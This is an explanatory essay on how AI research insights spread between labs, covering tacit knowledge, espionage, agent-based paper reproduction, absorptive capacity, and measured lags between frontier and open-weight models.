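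The rival explanation is that Chinese developers advanced through open research, their own talent and distillation. Aschenbrenner accepted part of this, attributing the quality of open models in 2024 to the years when American labs published nearly everything. Chinese companies' publications show their talent. DeepSeek developed its own form of compressed attention and Moonshot developed new links between layers, and a company that produces such methods can also rediscover some of its rivals' secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count distillation among the innovations behind DeepSeek's success. Even the American security agencies, which would know more than anyone about Chinese spying, gave distillation the central role, although they did so in a warning about distillation.

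Chinese developers' closeness to the frontier also counts against Aschenbrenner's valuation of the secrets. If the insights were worth 10 to 100 times the compute and had stayed secret, the American labs should have pulled far ahead. So either much of the value leaked, rivals rediscovered it, or it was smaller than he thought. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance, which favors the last explanation, at least for models released up to early 2025.

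Espionage could still be valuable. Like the gossip at San Francisco parties, a spy's report may be most useful when it identifies which published idea a rival has adopted. A developer with that tip could later publish its own results without revealing that it had help.

How much espionage shortens the diffusion lag depends on when the spying starts. A Level 4 operation takes about a year. In a takeoff at ten times today's pace, an agency that started from nothing would get its first secrets after about ten years' worth of progress at today's pace. An agency that already had a source inside the leading lab could get each new insight within days. This supports Aschenbrenner's call to tighten security early, whether or not anything important had leaked by 2026.

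## Why a description is often not enough to reproduce a result

Stolen training notes, a published paper and a rumor all give a rival a description of a method, though the notes have the most detail. Engineers who try to follow such a description often fail, because the people who described the method knew more than they put into words. Sociologists of science call this unwritten know-how tacit knowledge, a term they took from the chemist Michael Polanyi. The more of it a method requires, the longer a rival needs to put a leaked insight to use.

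### The laser nobody could build from articles

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) is the classic study, and its subject is the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defense laboratory first ran one in 1968 but kept it officially secret until announcing it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and at five in North America that had helped them.

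By then journals had published a good deal about the laser, and several groups had tried to build one from written sources alone. Collins met nobody who had succeeded that way. The laboratories that got a laser working had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had one.

Some of the gaps in the articles were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article proves you have done the work "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But groups also failed after visiting a willing host, because the hosts didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One group tried to machine the electrodes to that standard and found it impossible. Another group filed them roughly by hand, and an American laboratory used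 lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked perfectly.

Collins's sample was small, covering a dozen laboratories and one device, and he acknowledged that a group might reinvent the laser without help. A British government laboratory and a laboratory in France had a more advanced version at most six months after the Canadians.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), Collins described a measurement that took much longer to spread. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. For about twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire, while nobody in the West got above about 50 million. In 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but the Glasgow team still couldn't reproduce the result. He returned in the summer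 of 1999, and after another week's work the team measured a Q above 100 million.

The Moscow group had already published one of the main tricks, hanging the crystal in a thread with a film of fat where the two touch, but no one had a way to write down how much fat to use. The visitor greased the thread by running it behind his ear or across the bridge of his nose. This did not work for some of the Glasgow physicists because their skin was the wrong type.

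The Glasgow team thought they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a figure after getting it several times in a morning, while their visitor kept going for days, changing one small thing after another. Collins suggested that scientists should publish how many attempts a result took, so that others would know how long to keep trying.

### Skill that can disappear

Knowledge that exists only in people can be lost when they retire or die. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that this applies even to the atomic bomb. If every country stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no new designers, the physics would remain in the textbooks, but anyone who wanted a bomb would partly have to reinvent it.

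In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, one of Mackenzie and Spinardi's main pieces of evidence is the difficulty of copying a bomb from documents. In June 1945 the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi report that Soviet designers took slightly longer to copy it than the Americans had taken to invent it. Much of that time went into producing plutonium in a country ruined by war, so missing skill wasn't the only cause of the delay. They also accept that someone willing to take short cuts might put together a crude bomb fairly quickly.

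The United States had the same problem within its own borders. In 1952 it set up a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose designers could read everything Los Alamos had written. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, notes that their first two tests still failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was left standing. Livermore had chosen new designs and materials instead of copying the old ones, which made failure more likely. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably make a weapons program fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but will not stop it.

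Tacit knowledge also becomes less important as a technique matures. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Software can similarly reduce the need for tacit knowledge in AI. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention in a transformer, was hard to devise because it depends on how chips move data through memory, but engineers can now install it as ready-made code.

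### Machine learning on paper and in code

A paper on a machine learning method gives the main idea and leaves out many of the choices that made it work, even though the method consists entirely of instructions to a computer and could in principle be published in full. One example is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that OpenAI published in 2017 and later used to train language models on human feedback.

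The central formula of PPO fits on one line. A is how much better an action turned out than expected, and r is the updated model's probability of taking that action divided by the old model's. Training maximizes a score, the smaller of r × A and r′ × A, where r′ is r kept within a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. If A = 1, raising r from 1 to 1.2 raises the score from 1 to 1.2, but raising r further to 1.5 adds nothing. The formula therefore doesn't reward changing the model's behavior too much after one batch of experience.

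In 2020 Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues studied why PPO beat an older method called TRPO at controlling simulated robots. They found nine small adjustments in PPO's code, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually reducing the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. PPO's inventors had left these out of their paper or treated them as minor details. The adjustments accounted for most of PPO's advantage, so a rival who had only the formula would have missed most of the gain. Two years later Shengyi Huang and colleagues listed 37 implementation details that engineers need to reproduce PPO faithfully.

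Outsiders could find the adjustments because OpenAI had released code for PPO, but nobody outside a leading lab can search the code for its current language models. A developer may report that it removed low-quality web pages but not give the rule it used, and another rule would produce a different training set. The settings it publishes may also work well only with its own data and chips.

Methods can also fail at scale, and inventors often don't check for this. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computing power behind 36 insights used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3 model. For about half of them, the original researchers could have run their published experiments on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. But these figures leave out failed experiments and later tests of whether a method still helps a much larger model, which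 Barnett says may often take far more compute. A rival may therefore read that a method worked on a small model and still have to test it on a large one.

### AI agents that rebuild papers

Researchers can now measure how much a paper leaves out by asking AI agents, language models that can write and run code over many steps, to reproduce its results. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave agents twenty papers from a leading 2024 machine learning conference. The agents had to write all the code themselves, without looking at the authors' code. For each paper, the researchers and one of its authors listed the results and steps to check, 8,316 across the twenty papers, and a language model graded the agents' work against the list.

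The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent on average. Starace and colleagues also tested people with doctorates in machine learning on three of the papers. After 48 hours of work, the experts' best attempts averaged 41.4 percent, compared with 26.6 percent for OpenAI's o1. The experts completed less than half of the work even though the original authors had supplied clarifications for every paper.

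Agents have improved a great deal since then. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) note in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that scores on MLE-bench, a set of practical machine learning competitions, have risen from 17 to 64 percent. Agents may use any method in these competitions, so the scores measure engineering skill rather than the ability to reproduce a particular method.

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tested copying directly, on 100 papers from a conference held in late 2025. They chose one number from each paper and gave the agent a budget of chip time to reproduce it. They also sorted the papers by what the authors had released:

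| Released by the authors | Share of the conference's papers | Papers the best agent reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and model weights | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 44% | 27% |
| Data, but no code | 13% | 15% |

The fall from 41 to 15 percent is only a rough measure of how much useful knowledge is in the code and weights but missing from the paper, because authors who release nothing may also write vaguer papers. A determined person can recover some of the missing knowledge. In a project that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, a researcher reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code, though he worked on different papers and judged success differently.

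The agents also failed on papers for which everything had been released, mostly because of how they worked. Their most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. They also gave up early, using on average 29 percent of their chip budget when they failed. In the 48 attempts with the largest budgets, they used about 6 percent and succeeded once. The Glasgow physicists had also lacked patience, and learned it by watching someone more patient.

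These results probably understate what agents can do. Salunkhe and colleagues tested three open-weight models and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, but none of the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and they gave each agent only basic tools and one attempt per paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a failure is evidence about one model on one date. They gave groups of off-the-shelf agents a topic but no research ideas, and within weeks had more results in optimization theory and physical science than they could review. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked.

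If agents can fill in what a paper leaves out, a leaked description becomes much more valuable. A developer that hears of a rival's method would no longer need to hire someone who had used it, because its agents could try hundreds of settings and keep the ones that worked. The developer would still need chips to run those trials, and more chips if the method's benefit appears only in large models. Agents' logs also list every setting that failed, so a spy can copy know-how that once existed only in people's memories.

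### Research as the price of copying

The number of visits a laboratory needed before its TEA laser worked depended partly on the expertise it already had. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal found a similar pattern when they studied research spending by American companies. They called a company's ability to recognize, understand and use outside knowledge its absorptive capacity, and argued that companies acquire it mainly by doing their own research.

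In the model they published in 1989, a company's useful knowledge is

z = M + γ(θS + T)

where M is its own research, S is its rivals' research, θ is the share of S that leaks, and T is knowledge from public sources such as universities. The factor γ is absorptive capacity. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises with M.

Suppose rivals have done 100 units of research, half of it leaks, and there is no public research. A company that does 10 units of its own and can absorb a fifth of what leaks ends up with 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20 units of knowledge. If it does 30 units and can therefore absorb three fifths, it ends up with 30 + 0.6 × 50 = 60. The 20 extra units of research add 40 units of knowledge. Economists usually expect leaks to discourage research, since a company can wait and copy. Cohen and Levinthal showed that leaks can also encourage it, because a company that stops doing research loses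 the ability to copy.

Company accounts give some evidence on how this works in AI. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of it went on the final training runs that produced the models the companies released. They compared the results with their earlier estimate for OpenAI:

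| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| Zhipu AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $189 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $109 million |

Neither Chinese company used even a quarter of its research compute for final training runs, so leaks have not removed the need for experiments, as Epoch AI concludes. Cohen and Levinthal's account would lead us to expect this, because a company that copies a method has to run experiments to find out whether and how it works in its own models.

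We can't tell from the shares alone how much the two companies copied. "Everything else" covers experiments, basic research, artificially generated training data and models that were never released. MiniMax's larger share fits the idea that followers can skip some of the exploration, but about 40 percent of its final-run spending probably went on one video model. Denain and Wu estimate that its share would be about 12 percent without the video models, which is close to OpenAI's, though they think that estimate is too low. They also say that three companies are too few to settle the question.

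In absolute terms, MiniMax spent about a fortieth of what OpenAI did on everything except final training runs, and still produced competitive models. OpenAI's models were stronger, and its higher spending may partly reflect its wider range of products and research. But a company that had to discover everything itself would be unlikely to get that far on $109 million, so MiniMax probably saved a great deal by learning from others.

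Copying therefore seems to greatly reduce the compute a developer needs for experiments, without making experiments unnecessary. This helps a leader with far more chips than its rivals, because a shortage of chips slows the rivals' copying as well as their own research.

### Knowing that it can be done

On the opposing view, the most valuable secret is that a thing works at all. A physicist told Collins that the helium-neon laser took so much patience to line up that he wondered how its inventor had ever got it going. "Once you know it will go you can do it," he said. Followers can keep going because they know there is an answer, while an inventor has to decide how long to keep trying something that may be impossible. Followers can also ignore many approaches that others have shown to be worse.

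The "Nth Country Experiment", a secret American project in the 1960s, seems to support this view. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design an atomic bomb from unclassified information. They produced a design that the laboratory's experts thought would work. But they never had to make plutonium parts or set off explosives with precise timing, the steps where much of the tacit knowledge lay.

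The sapphire case shows that hearing a result is possible helps little if people doubt it. Western physicists had heard for twenty years that a high Q was possible, but they weren't sure they believed it. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow team did believe it, and they then persisted through months of failure. In AI, a released model removes this doubt on the first day because anyone can test it, but a rumor about an unreleased model leaves the doubt in place.

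Knowing that something works is also more useful to a follower who can search quickly. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI announced that about ten thousand of its agents had proved in 88 hours that the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year on the same question with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had solved it for two related sets of equations in August. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after word of their progress reached the company. OpenAI says an investigation ruled out any influence from his Codex prompts, but word of mouth could still have influenced the run.

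If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI needed little more than the news that the problem was within reach, along with enough compute for its agents to write some 130 billion tokens. Finding a proof this way is easier than finding a training method, because a computer can check each step of a proof and nobody has to train a large model to test it.

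## How long rivals took to reproduce key AI techniques

For a few famous advances in AI, public records show roughly when the inventor had the method, when outsiders first heard of it and when a rival first matched it. The diffusion lag starts when the inventor has the method. Outsiders learn that date late or never, so most published figures start from when outsiders first heard of the method.

| Advance | Inventor had it by | First public sign | First rival match | What rivals could learn from |
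|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-scale language models (OpenAI) | About January 2020 | Paper, May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher, December 2020 (7 months); full | Paper with the design and settings, but no code or weights |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) | Mid-2020 | Contest result, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 (7 months); partial | Outline of the design |
| ChatGPT-style post-training (OpenAI) | 2021 | InstructGPT, January 2022 | Anthropic's research assistant, April 2022 (3 months); same method, not yet a product | Detailed papers; Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI |
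| GPT-4-level models (OpenAI) | August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, February and March 2024 (11 to 12 months); full | Test scores, rumors, new recruits |
| Reasoning models (OpenAI's o1) | Unknown; work reportedly began in 2023 | Preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (4 months); nearly full on tests | Test scores and use of the product, but no method |
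| Fable 5.1-level models (Anthropic) | Before September 2026 | Release, September 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 (2 months); first open-weight match, on one index | Use of the product |

The last row gives dates for a level of ability rather than a technique, because the leading American labs now disclose too little about their methods for outsiders to date one.

GPT-4 took rivals the longest to reproduce. OpenAI's secrecy may have contributed, since it disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model. But OpenAI also kept quiet about how it trained o1, and DeepSeek matched o1 in four months. The two models differed more in how much they cost to copy. Matching GPT-4 required a training run on a scale that few companies had attempted, whereas DeepSeek could spend about a million dollars to add reasoning to a model it already had.

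### GPT-3 and the models that followed it

The most careful study of a single case is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), which Ben Cottier wrote for the research organization Rethink Priorities. Cottier spent about 500 hours on GPT-3 and eight similar models and consulted about 30 experts.

DeepMind was first to match GPT-3. It finished Gopher, a better model, in December 2020 but did not publish it for another year. DeepMind had a head start. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that work on larger language models began soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 gave the work an extra push. Google's research division had at least as many chips and engineers, yet it took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. Cottier concluded that these two labs had lacked only the insight that large language models are very useful and improve predictably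 with size, and that they got it from GPT-3.

Most other developers lacked the means. The first to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed was Meta, whose OPT-175B came out in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. It scored about 2 percent lower than GPT-3 on average over 14 tests. Cottier's estimates of what each project took are rough:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
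| All compute, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

Meta built its copy in less than three months, so most of the 23 months had passed before it began. By then Nvidia's newer chips were up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used, and free software for training very large models was available. A developer that waits can copy much more cheaply, but the leader has the capability to itself in the meantime.

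Cottier ranked compute as the main obstacle to copying GPT-3 and expertise as the second. In the average project he modeled, compute cost about 16 times as much as staff, though the true ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 81. A team also needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion weights or more. Spending more on compute could partly make up for less skill. With $2 million for compute, only the best three to seven labs could have copied GPT-3, but with $10 million, a team of four with that minimum combined experience could have done it.

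The details in the GPT-3 paper gave rivals fairly little help. Cottier estimated that knowing all of GPT-3's training settings saved a copier about 8 percent of the compute. The lack of public training code delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI, a volunteer group with no budget, by about two months. EleutherAI set out to copy GPT-3 but got only as far as a model with 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, using chips that a cloud company lent it for free.

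Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have built a model as capable as GPT-3 or discovered the scaling laws behind it in about six months, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 18 months. On that guess, secrecy would have gained OpenAI only months. He wrote that many of his estimates could be off by a factor of ten and that he had studied only one narrow kind of AI. He left out staff leaks and spying because he saw no sign that they had mattered.

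### AlphaFold 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4

The team that built RoseTTAFold knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention to compare related proteins, and that a single network turned those comparisons into a three-dimensional shape. DeepMind published the exact architecture and training method on July 15, 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half of AlphaFold 2's training compute, so its lower accuracy may be partly due to having less compute.

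ChatGPT surprised the public in November 2022, but other labs already knew its main training method. OpenAI had described training on human feedback in detail that March, and in April Anthropic published a paper on an assistant it had trained in a similar way. Anthropic did not open Claude to the public until March 2023, but it had the method before ChatGPT existed, so the gap of under four months between the two releases does not measure how long Anthropic took to reproduce it.

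Meta also knew how to do post-training, but this did not make up for a weaker base model. It trained the chat version of Llama 2 on human feedback and described the process at length in July 2023. In SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, which averages four benchmarks, Llama 2 scores 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 75.7. No open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo on this measure until Llama 3.1 in July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-3.5 Turbo was released.

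Open developers took 21 months to go clearly past GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 and scored 94.1 on SemiAnalysis' scale, close to the 95.5 of GPT-4o, OpenAI's stronger successor to GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications) and training V3 took about 3×10^24, a seventh as many. If algorithms improve threefold a year, 21 months of progress should cut the compute needed by a factor of 3^1.75, or 6.8. DeepSeek cut it by about that much and got a stronger model than GPT-4, so it did somewhat better than a developer that had only kept up with the whole industry's methods.

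### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024, after reportedly working on reasoning models since 2023. o1 did far better than GPT-4o on hard science and math questions. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes this improvement to a new method that used little extra training compute, which makes o1 an unusually clear case of an algorithmic insight.

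DeepSeek put an early reasoning model online in November 2024 and released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview. The lag is only a month if measured from the version of o1 that DeepSeek compared R1 with, as Lockwood notes in *DeepSeek R1*. DeepSeek reported scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* rates o1 slightly higher, because developers tend to publish the comparisons that suit them.

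DeepSeek's papers gave enough detail for outsiders to estimate R1's compute. DeepSeek first trained V3, which uses 37 billion weights for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that took about 3.3×10^24 operations. It then applied reinforcement learning for about 8,000 steps. If each step used 1,024 questions, with 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer, the model would have written about 2 trillion tokens. At eight operations per weight per token, this stage would have taken about 6×10^23 operations and cost roughly $1 million. The numbers of questions and answers come from an earlier DeepSeek paper, so the true cost could easily be half as much.

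Training R1 took about 4×10^24 operations in total. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1 is 4×10^25, ten times as much, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning stage added little. The tenfold difference therefore comes mostly from the base models, V3 and GPT-4o, and doesn't show that DeepSeek found a way to teach reasoning with less computation.

DeepSeek could follow so quickly because the new stage, reasoning training, was cheap enough for dozens of companies to afford, and DeepSeek already had the rest. Epoch AI argues that a good base model is most of the difficulty, and that DeepSeek had developed most of R1's ingredients during 2024. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2025 that "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains".

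GPT-3 was different, because its abilities appeared only at a scale that few developers could pay for. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, separates methods that help models of every size from those that, like the transformer, help mainly at scale. Together, three methods that work at every size cut the compute needed for a small model by a factor of about 3.5, while the transformer cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 for large ones. A developer with few chips can test and adopt a method that works at every size almost at once, but may not notice the benefit of one that needs a large model.

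DeepSeek's R1 caught up with o1 in four months, but DeepSeek was still behind OpenAI, which had announced o3 in December 2024, before R1 came out. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, though that figure probably counts only the reasoning stage.

Other companies matched the scores with the help of distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on reasoning written by R1, then used only about 10^23 operations for reinforcement learning. The model performed about as well as o1 and R1. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. It also scored well, and its reinforcement learning took less than 10^20 operations, thousands of times fewer than R1's. Such scores don't show that a company could have built a reasoning model on its own.

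### What release dates conceal

Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than five months after OpenAI's o1 preview. But Epoch AI reports a rumor that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If the rumor is true, the gap between the releases was more than ten times as long as Anthropic took to reproduce the method. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so counting from the announcement understates its lead.

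The true lag between two companies is the gap between their releases, plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower did. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind published Gopher 19 months later, in December 2021. OpenAI had held its paper back for about four months, by Cottier's estimate, and DeepMind had had Gopher for twelve months before publishing. The true lag was therefore about 19 + 4 − 12 = 11 months. Companies now rarely disclose these delays, so outsiders can't calculate the lag for recent models.

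Failed attempts to copy a technique also mostly go unreported. EleutherAI's shortfall is on record because it worked in the open. Cottier also identified a Chinese model, PanGu-alpha, that had more weights than GPT-3 but used only about a sixth of the training compute, and he was 90 percent confident that it was less capable. A company that tried to match GPT-4 in 2023 and gave up would have had no reason to announce it. The table also includes only famous advances that some rival matched. If a lab has a training trick that nobody else has found, outsiders can't measure how long it has stayed secret because they don't know it exists. The recorded lags are therefore probably shorter than the average for all valuable insights.

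A long lag doesn't always mean that the technique was secret. Josephson cites multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. Researchers published it in 2019 but tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem. Developers adopted it years later in larger models, such as Falcon and Google's PaLM, once memory had become a constraint.

### The gap in late 2026

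Open-weight models give the most regular evidence, because anyone can test them and their release dates are public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took each major open model's score on an Artificial Analysis index and looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

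The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on November 4. It grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so measuring it on a release date understates how far behind followers usually are. The gaps at release have not steadily grown or shrunk. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December.

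The result depends heavily on the test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the evaluation group METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models complete half the time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks only at cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

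| Estimate | Basis | Gap between open and closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis index, December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Its own index of many benchmarks, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

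Developers can train toward a public benchmark, deliberately or not, but not toward a private one, so the larger gap on private tests suggests that some of the followers' apparent closeness comes from such training. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Barry's later figure is at the low end of that range.

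Estimates based on the same kind of data can differ depending on which models are compared. SemiAnalysis matches DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o, which would put it about seven months behind. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb matches it with the older Claude 3 Opus and gets 9.8 months, the widest gap in that count. The gaps have since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months.

These gaps have several causes, since an open developer may lack an insight, have fewer chips or have worse data. On the growth rates used earlier, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be ten months behind even if every insight leaked immediately. The gap on private benchmarks is about that size, which leaves little for secret methods to explain. The three- and four-month gaps are smaller than a shortage of chips alone would produce, so distillation, better use of compute or training toward the tests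 must be offsetting some of that shortage.

A two-month gap also cannot be the time Moonshot took to copy Fable 5.1. If a large training run takes about three months, as Epoch AI supposes, Moonshot must have begun training before Fable 5.1 came out, unless it only gave an existing model further post-training. Much of the recent closeness between rivals may come from their working on the same known ideas at the same time. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* describes K3 as the work of a lab that scaled up familiar data, algorithms and tools. It credits K3 with cutting a gap of six to nine months to perhaps three to five. R1, by contrast, was a quick switch to a new kind of model.

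All these lags come from years in which the leading models improved at a fairly steady rate, so we can't tell from them whether followers would speed up along with the leader during takeoff. According to Mozilla, the length of the longest task that the best closed models can do doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so the leader can handle tasks 1.7 times as long as the best open model can. If progress ran ten times faster and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the leader would be eight doublings ahead and could handle tasks 256 times as long as the best open model could.

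## Measuring spillovers from papers, patents, hiring records and model scores

Release dates show how soon rivals matched a few famous models. Economists who study other industries try to measure spillovers across thousands of companies, meaning the benefits that one company's research brings to others that did not pay for it. They track how knowledge moves through records such as citations and job changes. For language models, researchers can also compare test scores with the compute used to achieve them. All of these methods work worst for the handful of developers at the frontier.

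### Patent citations

A patent lists earlier inventions that it builds on, so a citation from one company's patent to another's suggests that knowledge passed between them. But companies in the same field often cluster in one place, and their patents would often cite each other even if nobody there ever talked. Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson controlled for this clustering in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (1993). They took American patents from 1975 and 1980 and collected the later patents that cited them. They matched each citing patent with a control from the same technology class and about the same date that did not cite the original. They then compared how often the citing patents and the controls came from the same metropolitan area as the original patent.

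Suppose 6 percent of the citing patents and 2 percent of the controls came from the same area as the original patent. Industry clustering would explain the 2 percent, and the other 4 points would count as local spillover. After excluding companies' citations of their own patents, Jaffe and his colleagues found that citing patents were two to six times as likely as controls to come from the same metropolitan area as the original.

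The result depends on how closely the controls match. When Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean used much narrower technology classes in 2005, the local effect within the United States disappeared, although citations still clustered by country. Patent examiners also add citations to work the inventor may never have seen. Juan Alcácer and Michelle Gittelman found in 2006 that examiners had inserted two thirds of the citations on the average patent.

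Patents are a nearly useless measure of spillovers in frontier AI, because developers have little reason to patent their algorithmic insights. A patent makes its owner publish the method, usually 18 months after filing, and by then the insight may be worthless. The owner would also struggle to enforce the patent, since outsiders can't see how a rival trained its model. Google holds a patent on the transformer, but its rivals all use transformers too.

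Counting citations between research papers also misses whatever developers keep secret. It would make DeepSeek, which publishes a lot, look like a major source of the industry's knowledge, and Anthropic, which publishes little about its methods, look like a minor one.

### From job histories to a measure of knowledge

Job records cover some of the movement that patents miss. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) uses about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023, collected by the data company Revelio Labs. Wang and his colleagues searched job titles and descriptions for AI-related keywords, found about 1.2 million AI workers, and traced each one from employer to employer.

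For each company, they calculated an "AI pool":

AI pool = Σ pᵢ × aᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the company's AI recruits who came from employer i, and aᵢ is the share of employer i's staff who do AI work. Suppose a company hires ten AI workers, eight from a bank where 1 percent of the staff do AI work and two from a software company where 10 percent do. Its pool is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 percent. If it had hired eight from the software company and two from the bank, the pool would be 8.2 percent.

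They then tested whether companies with a larger pool had higher sales, after allowing for materials, capital, and the numbers of AI and other workers. The sample was 3,502 companies listed on American stock markets, of which 2,189 had hired AI workers from elsewhere. The estimated effect was about 0.5 percent, meaning that a company with twice the pool sold roughly 0.35 percent more from the same inputs. Earlier studies of ordinary IT workers found effects of 2 to 3 percent. But AI workers made up only 0.2 percent of the workforce, against 2 percent for IT workers, so Wang and colleagues concluded that AI spillovers are two to three times as large relative to the number of workers.

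They also found that the gains came mainly from hiring people who had worked in flat organizations, those with few layers of management. However, they measured flatness by dividing a company's total staff by its number of management levels, which could not exceed 12. A company with 100,000 employees and ten levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 100 employees and two levels scores 50. The gains may therefore have come mainly from hiring people from large companies.

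Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a well-run company may both sell more and attract recruits from the best places. Wang and colleagues therefore used differences in how strictly states enforce non-competes, which affect who can move but should not otherwise affect the recruiting company's sales. The estimated effect remained positive but grew so much that they trusted only its direction.

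The hiring measure would be of little use for studying OpenAI or Anthropic, partly because neither was a listed company in the years studied. It also counts a recruit for more if a larger share of the old employer's staff did AI work. That share is 100 percent at a small consultancy that employs only AI specialists, and far smaller at a company as large as Google. Someone who built chatbots for the consultancy would therefore count as bringing more knowledge than someone who helped train Gemini.

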